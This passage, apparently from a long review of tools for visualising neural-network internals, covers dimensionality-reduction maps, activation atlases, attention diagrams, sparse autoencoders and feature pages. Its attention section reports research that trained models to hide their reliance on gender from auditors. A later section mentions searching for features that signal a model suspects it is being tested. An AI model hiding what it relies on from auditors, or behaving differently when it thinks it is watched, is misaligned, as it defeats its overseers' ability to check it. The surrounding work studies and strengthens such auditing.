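| B | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 0.5 | −4.24 | −1.41 |
| D | −2 | −4 | −0.5 | −4.24 | 1.41 |

The horizontal position is 0.707 × unit 1 + 0.707 × unit 2, and the vertical position is 0.707 × unit 1 − 0.707 × unit 2. The plot leaves out unit 3, which accounts for about 1% of the total variance.

A PCA map can shorten distances between points but never lengthen them. For example, A and B are 3 apart in the layer and 2.83 apart on the map. Points that are far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the layer, but points that are close together on the map may differ greatly in a direction it doesn't show. If a layer had 528 channels that all varied equally and independently, two axes would capture only 0.4% of the variance. A tool should display the percentage of variance its map captures next to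 the plot.

PCA's axes can be interpreted, since a tool can list how much each unit contributes to them. But PCA is a linear projection, so if the points lie on a curved sheet, like a rolled-up carpet, it puts separate layers of the roll on top of each other.

### t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours together

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, wanted a map that keeps very similar points close together, even if it distorts longer distances. Their method, t-SNE, first converts the distances *d* from each point into similarities:

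similarity to a neighbour = *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²), divided by the sum of that quantity over all other points

With *σ* = 1, neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 get similarities of 81%, 18% and 1%. *σ* determines how far a point's neighbourhood extends, and the program chooses it separately for each point. The user sets only the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, which is usually between 5 and 50. The similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A, so the program then averages the two for each pair and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over the whole dataset.

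On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is now their distance on the page. These similarities also add up to 1. The program starts from random positions and moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the layer's similarities *p* and the map's similarities *q*:

mismatch = sum over all pairs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

This formula penalises separating neighbours much more than placing dissimilar points close together, so the program gives priority to keeping neighbours together. A pair with a similarity of 0.2 in the layer and 0.01 on the map adds 0.6 to the mismatch. If the numbers are reversed, the pair contributes −0.03, and the mistake increases the mismatch only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for other pairs.

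The two similarity formulas differ because a flat page has too little room for all the points that are moderately far from a given point in many dimensions. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve for the map too, and its points crowded into the middle. A pair's similarity falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 with the bell curve, and at about 10 with 1/(1 + *d*²). The longer distance gives the groups room to separate, but the method itself therefore produces part of the white space between them.

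UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced ten years later, connects each point to its *k* nearest neighbours. The link to the nearest has a strength of 1, and the others weaken with distance:

strength = *e*^(−(distance − distance to the nearest neighbour)/*σ*)

The program chooses *σ* so that the strengths add up to log₂ *k*. For a point with four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the strengths are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. If a link's strength is *a* measured from one end and *b* from the other, UMAP uses *a* + *b* − *ab*. It then lays out the graph by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. McInnes and colleagues mapped 3 million word vectors with UMAP in about 200 minutes, whereas t-SNE needed several days.

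### Why every flat map distorts

A flat map of points from a space with more dimensions can show differences in distance that don't exist. In three dimensions, four points can all be 1 apart, at the corners of a pyramid with triangular sides. On a flat page, three of them can form a triangle with equal sides, but the only place equally far from all three corners is the centre, at a distance of 0.58. A square gives four distances of 1 and two of 1.41. No flat arrangement makes all six distances equal. The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that ten dimensions have room for 11 equidistant points, and a layer of 528 units has room for 529.

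Even a map that doesn't preserve exact distances can't always keep neighbours close and everything else farther away. For example, a photograph of a street might resemble six others, one for each of six things in it, although those six don't resemble each other. On a page, at most five points can lie within 1 centimetre of a central point and more than 1 centimetre from one another, so the sixth photograph must be either too far from the street or too close to a photograph it doesn't resemble.

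Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three are not enough for a large dataset. However, this majority is taken over all possible graphs, and the representations in a trained network may be much more orderly than a typical graph. The result rules out a general guarantee that a map will preserve neighbours, but a good map of a particular layer may still be possible.

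### Which readings are safe

The size of a group on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not indicate how much its members vary, because both methods adjust for the distances between neighbouring points. If the four distances in the UMAP example were 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the program would choose a *σ* ten times as large and get exactly the same strengths. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally dense.

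The gaps between groups are no more reliable. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use the fact that adding the same number to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of the similarity formula by the same factor, so it cancels out. For example, if points are 1 apart within a group and 10 apart across groups, the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to each gives distances of 100.005 and 100.5, so members of different groups are now only 0.5% farther apart than members of the same group. Yet t-SNE can produce an identical map, with two clearly separated groups.

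A number can reveal the difference that the map hides. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

silhouette score = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

In this example the score drops from 0.9 to 0.005. Bergam and colleagues did the same with measurements of 2,638 real cells, creating an impostor dataset with much weaker groups but an almost indistinguishable map. The impostor still preserves the order of each point's neighbours from nearest to farthest, which is what t-SNE was designed to keep.

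They also show that t-SNE maps can hide groups. In many dimensions, the points of a dataset are often almost equally far from each other, in which case the centre is only about 0.7 times as far from each point as the other points are. When the researchers added one point at the centre of a dataset with two clear groups, the groups disappeared from the t-SNE map, but a PCA plot still showed them. They also prove that t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the rest, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers in ordinary groups.

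Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, find a related fault when they place a new input on an existing map. As the input changes gradually, its position can jump from one group to another, so the map shows a gap where the data may have none. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially in small datasets.

These methods are nonetheless useful for some purposes. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, compared earlier tests of the methods and sorted common readings by the method that suits them better:

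| What the user wants to know | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Which points are neighbours | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Whether there are distinct groups | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Which points are outliers | t-SNE or UMAP |
| How far apart two points or groups are | PCA |
| How dense a group is | PCA |
| How clearly known classes separate | PCA |

The table ranks methods, but a high rank doesn't mean a method is reliable. In one of the studies behind it, people found outliers more accurately with t-SNE or UMAP than with PCA. This is compatible with Bergam and colleagues' proof that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. The safest way to use a t-SNE or UMAP map is to find possible neighbours and groups, then check them in the layer itself. A tool can make this easy by listing a point's true nearest neighbours when the user clicks on it.

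Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for all six purposes the review considered. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and some cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that the method preserves the data's overall structure. McInnes and colleagues believe UMAP preserves more of this structure than t-SNE does, but advise against using UMAP when it is the main interest.

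Jeon and colleagues judged papers by the method alone, because almost none reported the method's settings. They also interviewed 12 researchers, three of whom used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. About half of the papers that used PCA misapplied it too, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use PCA to look for groups, which it shows poorly.

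### The activation atlas

A map of dots tells users which inputs a network treats as similar, but not what they have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with pictures. Their atlas of a layer in GoogLeNet takes five steps:

1. Run a million random training photographs through the network and record all the activations at one random position in each, which yields a million vectors of about 500 numbers.
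2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Generate a picture of each average by feature visualisation, and make it larger if the cell contains more vectors.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, according to their average attribution.

The result resembles a map of what the layer distinguishes. In the middle layer mixed4c, animal heads occupy one corner, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but in the last layer they merge into a single picture that supports the class "sandbar".

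Users can also fade out everything that doesn't support a chosen class. For "fireboat", the atlas of layer mixed4d then shows windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network apparently uses the same detectors for both classes and distinguishes them by the water.

#### Mistakes that the atlas revealed

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues changed the layout so that a picture's horizontal position showed how much more its activations supported one class than the other. They used t-SNE to group similar pictures vertically. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they noticed a round, shiny, metallic object on the scuba diver's side. The same activations strongly supported "steam locomotive", so the network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They tested this by pasting a locomotive into a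 photograph of a snorkeller, which raised the score for "scuba diver".

Another comparison revealed a detector that responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball". In a third case, noodles made the network more likely to classify a frying pan as a wok, but this effect was weaker, as expected from the noodles' position nearer the middle of the plot.

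Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches on 1,000 photographs for each pair of classes. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, or in half of them when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tested a patch of random noise, to rule out that the patches worked only by covering up evidence. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network are far more reliable, but these came from a person's understanding of what the network had learned. The researchers chose striking examples and studied one network, so the rates aren't a measure of how often an atlas will reveal such a weakness.

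In these comparisons, the horizontal axis measured a defined quantity, and the researchers tested their guesses by changing the input. False conclusions are easier to draw from the ordinary atlas, because UMAP's layout determines which vectors share a cell, and those vectors may not be similar in the layer. If one vector is (8, 0) and the other is (0, 8), the cell shows a picture of their average, (4, 4), a combination that neither photograph produced. Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the vectors directly in the layer, but they found the pictures less interpretable and couldn't zoom in as smoothly.

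The arrangement of an atlas also changes with UMAP's settings and from layer to layer, so a user can't follow a region through the network or compare two versions of a model. A path on the map from one fruit to many fruits may not be a smooth path in the layer. An atlas is built from a sample of existing photographs, so it can't show combinations of units that those photographs never produce.

#### A map with a meaningful distance for text

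Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2022), in *EBBE-Text*, also build their map around a quantity that matters to the network. Their tool is for networks that sort texts into two classes. The last layer of such a network draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden representations, and the distance of a text from it is

distance = |*w* · *h* + *b*| / length of *w*

where *h* is the text's representation, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant in the last layer. With *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *h* = (2, 1), the distance is 10/5 = 2. The tool divides the texts into small neighbourhoods and draws the boundary in each as a straight line, so a user can compare a text with a similar one that fell just on the other side. A short distance indicates an uncertain prediction. The map still has to flatten the neighbourhoods themselves, and the user has to read the texts to work out why the boundary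 separates them.

### Grids of units and lines over words

ActiVis uses a grid to show the individual units that maps hide. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (*ActiVis*, 2018) developed this Facebook tool with more than 15 of the company's engineers and researchers. Each column is a unit, each row is an input or a group of inputs, and a darker cell means a stronger activation. For a group, the cell shows the average activation.

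The tool had to handle mixed data, since one model at Facebook might use the text of a post, its photographs and information about the user. A grid works for all of these because it shows the units' responses rather than the inputs. Users define a group of inputs by any property they understand, such as a phrase, an age range or the model's own prediction. They can sort the columns by one group's activations to see whether other rows have the same pattern. Pointing at a row highlights its inputs on a t-SNE map beside the grid.

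Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts questions into six types. The network misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions, and a user notices that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user adds all "What is" questions to the grid as a new row. The row's activations show no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different purposes of these questions.

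Averages, like maps, can hide information. If half the questions in a group activate a unit at 10 and the rest at 0, the cell looks the same as if all of them activated it at 5. Some researchers at Facebook objected to summary statistics for this reason, so the developers added the t-SNE map. Three employees tried the finished tool on their own models for about an hour. One found units that never activated and decided to change the training settings. The study had no comparison group, and it doesn't report whether the change improved the model.

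LSTMVis, by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), shows how the hidden state of a recurrent network changes from one word to the next, which grids of inputs and maps don't show. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and update their hidden state at each word. The tool plots the words along the horizontal axis and draws a line for each unit, whose height shows the unit's activation. Hundreds of lines are hard to read together, so the user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool picks out the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase.

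For "the old red car stopped" and a threshold of 0.5, two units might have these activations:

| | the | old | red | car | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both units are active throughout "old red car", but only unit A switches on and off with the phrase. The user can exclude units like B and search a large collection of text for other passages where the remaining units follow the same pattern. If the matches are all descriptions of objects, the units may track such phrases, but the user can discard that idea if the matches have nothing in common. The lines alone don't provide this check, although the search still only shows that the units' activity and the phrases occur together.

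### Attention diagrams

Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks for text, and their attention heads seem to show directly how words affect each other. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, a tool that writes the sentence in two columns and draws lines from each token to the tokens a head takes information from. A stronger line means a larger attention weight, which is how much the head uses that token relative to the others. Another screen shows small versions of these diagrams for all heads in all layers.

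One of Vig's examples used the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". In one head of the language model GPT-2, the line from "She" led mainly to "nurse" and the line from "He" mainly to "doctor". This suggested a gender stereotype and a place in the network to look for its cause.

The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 400 attention weights per head and 57,600 in total, so a user has to choose a few diagrams. With so many to choose from, the user can easily find one that happens to fit what they already believe.

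#### The dispute about attention as explanation

Many researchers used to highlight the words with the largest attention weights and present them as the reasons for an output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks with a layer of attention before the output. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving out a word. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the network gave the same verdict with weights that emphasised words such as "was".

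For example, if two words each have a value of 2 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. Swapping the weights changes which word is highlighted but not the result. Similar values are likely in a recurrent network because the hidden state at each word contains information about the words around it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire models to give the same answers with different attention. This worked, but on some tasks the weights could not move far from the original ones without making the predictions worse. They also transferred the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It performed better with the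 original weights than with the alternatives, so the original weights contained useful information about the words. On some of the tasks, giving every word the same weight barely reduced accuracy, so those tasks can't settle the dispute.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed parts of the input from the attention layer and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the part with the largest attention weight often left the decision unchanged. Removing parts in an order calculated using gradients usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention weight, so attention was at best a noisy guide to which parts mattered.

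Attention weights, like feature visualisations, can be manipulated to mislead an auditor. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models to give little attention to certain words, such as those indicating gender, while still relying on them. The models lost little accuracy, and people who saw their attention weights were less likely to notice that the models relied on gender.

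The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that several explanations of one output may be plausible, so finding alternative weights doesn't rule out the original ones. Jain and Wallace want to know what produced the output. A user deciding whether a model discriminates needs to know this too, and none of the experiments shows that attention weights alone can reveal it.

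#### What an attention line means in a transformer

In a transformer, an attention weight determines how much of a position's information a head uses, but it does not measure that position's influence on the output. The head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors differ in size, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) stress in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. A diagram that draws larger weights as thicker lines would therefore show the smaller contribution with the thicker line.

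*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that in several middle layers, more than half of BERT's attention went to a marker that separates sentences. Changing that attention had little effect on the output, so the heads probably attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply. The label on a line can also mislead in later layers, because the vector at "doctor", for example, may by then contain information from the whole sentence.

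Transformer researchers treat an attention diagram as evidence of where a head reads from, and use other methods to find out what it does with the information. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors split each head into one calculation that selects positions and another that determines what the head copies from them. This helped them identify induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, such a head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes it more likely as the next token. The attention is easy to see in a diagram, but confirming the effect on the prediction requires examining the weights or intervening on the network.

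Even then, the line from "Harry" to "Potter" doesn't show why the head attended to that position. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) addresses this by splitting the score behind an attention weight into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. A user can then see which properties of the two tokens the head matched, provided the features have a clear meaning.

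## Pages that collect the evidence about one feature

A feature page shows the evidence about one feature on a single screen, including passages that activate it, how strongly and how often it activates, how it affects the output, and a short label. Most such pages for language models describe features found by a sparse autoencoder, because many researchers thought single units responded to too many unrelated things to be worth a page each. In October 2026, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, disputed that view.

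### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the hidden representations of the first. It rewrites each representation as a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the representation from that list. According to Barez and colleagues, the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding. It has two steps and a measure of error:

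- encoder: *f* = *Ex* + *b*, with negative values replaced by zero
- decoder: *x̂* = *Df* + *c*
- loss: |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × the sum of the activations in *f*

Here *x* is the hidden representation, *f* is the list of feature activations and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights in *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* until the loss is low over a large amount of text. The first term of the loss penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature.

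Suppose a layer has only two units but represents three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. The encoder multiplies the representation by each direction and adds up the products. For the representation (−1, 1.73), with both constants at zero, it gives these results:

| Feature | Direction | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Korean text | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 2 |
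| Web requests | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the Korean direction by 2, which restores the representation apart from rounding. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The first unit alone cannot identify the feature, because its activation would also be −1 for a web request of the same strength. The list of features separates Korean from web requests, so features are better basic elements for a display than units are.

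The separation depends on few features being active at once. If citations and Korean text both have a strength of 2, the representation is (1, 1.73), and the encoder gives each an activation of only 1. The reconstruction is half as long as it should be, the squared error is 1, and the loss rises to 1.2.

The penalty also makes the trained activations slightly too weak. In the first case, lowering the Korean activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total falls. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

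Real autoencoders are much larger. In 2023, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and units without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

#### What the autoencoder gets wrong

An autoencoder's reconstruction always leaves something out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, estimated in 2024 how much a model's predictions worsen when one layer's residual stream is replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to convert the drop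 in prediction quality into computing power accurately. Even if the estimate is imprecise, a set of feature pages can look complete while the model relies on information that none of them covers.

Barez and colleagues list several other faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Another fault is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on the word "lion" because a separate lion feature already accounts for it. The page for the animal feature would show many examples of animals but not this gap, because it displays only text that activates the feature.

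### The parts of a feature page

Neuronpedia is a public website where users can browse the features of many open models. They can look up a feature by its number, search the labels, or enter text and see which features it activates. Even a small model like Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers, would need more than 400,000 pages.

The most prominent part of a page is usually the list of top examples, the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The colour behind each token shows how strongly the feature activates there. If a feature responds to bread recipes, the highlighting can show whether it is active on the word "dough", on verbs such as "knead" or throughout the recipe.

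A page should also show the text on both sides of a highlighted token, because the feature may relate to what comes next. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a unit for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often, the unit was predicting that the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool missed this because it considered only the preceding words.

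Below the top examples, many pages show passages with weaker activations, and the designer has to decide how to divide the range. Suppose a feature has 1,000 recorded activations, of which 990 are below 2 and ten are between 10 and 20. If the tool sorts them by strength into ten groups of 100, nine groups contain only weak activations, and the tenth mixes 90 weak ones with all ten strong ones. If it divides the scale from 0 to 20 into ten equal steps, the lowest step contains 990 activations, the next four are empty, and the last five share the ten strong ones. The second method shows more clearly what the feature does when it activates strongly, while the first is closer to what a user will see in ordinary text. Cammarata prefers to keep each unit's own range rather than standardise it.

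A histogram lets users judge how much of the feature's activity the examples represent. It plots the number of tokens at each level of activation, usually with a figure for how often the feature is active at all. In the case above, a tall bar at the left and a few low ones at the right would show that the top ten examples account for only 1% of the activations. The histogram can't show whether the weak activations have the same meaning as the strong ones, so users have to read examples of both to find out.

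#### Tokens that the feature promotes

The examples concern what activates a feature. A separate list concerns its effect, and contains the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The tool calculates

effect on a token = *d* · *u*

where *d* is the feature's direction and *u* is the vector that the model uses to score that token. If *d* is (2, 1), a token with the vector (3, 1) gets an effect of 7, and one with (−1, 0) gets −2. The first would appear among the promoted tokens and the second among the suppressed ones. This covers only the direct effect. A feature in an early layer may act mainly through later layers, in which case the list can look like a random selection of words.

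The list of words a unit promotes can show a connection that is hard to see in the examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, describes a unit in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The unit promotes "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Passages about hacking and the Bible would look unrelated to someone reading only the examples, and an automatic description of what activates the unit does not mention John.

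That unit promotes "John" when its activation is negative. In many current models, a unit multiplies two sums, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers call the two signs the unit's poles. If the positive pole promotes a token, the negative pole suppresses it, and the two poles can respond to different texts. A page about such a unit therefore needs a set of examples for each pole. A feature of a standard sparse autoencoder needs only one set because its activation is never negative.

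Neuronpedia also lets users test a feature on their own text and, for some models, strengthen the feature and see how the model's answer changes. Both controls help users check a guess about what a feature does. For example, if a feature seems to detect bread, a user can enter a soup recipe to see whether the feature also responds to other food.

### When the strongest examples mislead

A list of top examples depends on which texts the tool searched. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on dates of battles and 6 on case numbers. If the tool searches a collection of history articles, the top examples will all be dates of battles, and the unit will look like a detector for military history. If it searches court rulings that mention no battles, the same unit will look like a detector for case numbers. Both lists are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could mistake it for a full description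 of the unit.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports this in a real model. The top examples for one unit seemed to show a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. The same happened with directions across many units, so replacing units with directions does not remove the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the arrangement of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

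Weaker examples from the same dataset only partly solve this problem. They would reveal case numbers in a mixed dataset, but not in one without court rulings. A feature page should therefore name the dataset its examples come from, and ideally offer examples from a second one. The risk is greater when an auditor uses the tool, because the behaviour they are looking for may occur only in texts that ordinary datasets lack.

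### How automatic labels are scored

Hundreds of thousands of labels are too many to write by hand, so a language model usually writes them from the examples. Most users read the label first, such as "instructions for baking bread", and may read nothing else. Researchers test a label by asking another model to make predictions from the label alone.

In one test, called simulation, the second model reads the label and estimates the activation on each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. Early results were poor. Cammarata, who started such a project at OpenAI, reports that in 2023 only about 1.7% of a language model's units counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

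Labels have improved considerably since then. In the Goodfire paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, had AI agents describe single units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion weights. The agents ran experiments on each unit before describing it, and the researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and decided whether a passage would activate the unit. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. A user searching for rare cases could still get mostly false positives. Suppose a unit activates in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Among 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the unit and 4,995 that don't, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be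 correct.

Random texts also make the test easy. For a unit that detects Colorado, the label "US states" could score nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. The test would need passages about other states, such as Utah, to tell the two labels apart. Tigges and colleagues mention a Colorado unit with a rare second role connected with tornadoes, and a label that omitted the tornadoes would score only slightly lower in either kind of test.

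Their simulation test measured how useful the simulated activations were to the model, rather than how well they correlated with the real ones. Switching a unit off makes the model's predictions worse, and putting simulated activations in place of the real ones undoes some of that damage. In the range where units are strongly active, the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if switching off a unit raised the model's error by 0.10 and the best possible replacement removed 0.08 of that, the simulated activations would remove about 0.06.

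A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that causes the activation. However, as with generated images, an extreme input may be poor evidence of what causes moderate activations.

#### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good score shows that a label predicts activations, not that the model learned the feature or uses it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

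An autoencoder can find features even in an untrained network, because the text that goes into the network is still full of patterns. Every occurrence of "bread" starts with the same vector, and random weights turn it into another vector that the autoencoder can pick out. The feature's page would show passages with "bread" highlighted, and the label "the word *bread*" would be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about bread.

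The result means that plausible examples and a high label score are too weak a test, because features from a network that cannot do anything would also pass. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but intervening on them is a more informative test. If strengthening a feature changes the model's answers in the way you would expect from its label, the feature has at least some connection with what the model does.

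### Too many features for one conversation

Even when feature pages are good, users need a way to decide which to open. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes how its researchers look for features that are active in worrying transcripts, such as features suggesting that a model suspects it is being tested. The autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations. Many of the features concern grammar or the choice of a particular word, and the researchers call these "boring".

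One experimental way to reduce the number of activations to inspect is to average the residual stream over all tokens in one turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on those averages. If 50 features are active at a time, a turn of 1,000 tokens yields 50 activations instead of 50,000.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model incorrectly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic. The most active feature of the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is far more useful for finding errors.

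Averaging features also loses some detail, because token-level features often preserve particular words. In the same comparison, a language model acting as judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, using only the list of active features. It succeeded 95% of the time with token-level features and 74% with averaged ones. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it preferred the averaged features in 77% of cases. A tool could show the averaged features first and let the user open the token-level ones for a turn that looks suspicious.

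### The dispute over units and learned features

Some of this effort would be unnecessary if single units were understandable. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that most of them are, and that the field abandoned them because it misread its early evidence. He helped produce some of that evidence.

Cammarata's case begins with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, where he and Chris Olah found a car feature in 2019 whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. They took this as a sign of superposition. If the network were storing the car there, later units would have to combine the signals from the dog units to recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit does this, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the pattern.

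He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had once found almost no interpretable units in the last layer, but he considers 99% to 100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Units in the small networks had broader meanings, such as one unit for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition would instead lead one to expect more units that mix unrelated things in the small networks.

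Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit branches out from its original job during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of its examples would look arbitrary without this history. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

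*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes the researcher's new view that GoogLeNet's unit for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If he is right, the unit detects a single feature and "V shape" is a good label, but a user still can't tell from that unit whether the network saw a cat or a car.

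Other researchers have found support for units by studying what they do instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" unit is perfectly clear by this measure, even though the hackers and evangelists associated with it have little in common. Tigges and colleagues grouped each unit's activations by which other units drive it and which use its output. Most units had only one group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers accept that some units are polysemantic.

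Learned features may be less of an alternative to units than they seem. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Cammarata, in which the sparse autoencoders Cammarata examined mostly found copies of existing units. This would fit the finding by Arora and colleagues, described earlier, that autoencoders did not explain verb agreement with fewer parts than units did.

#### Objections to single units

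According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

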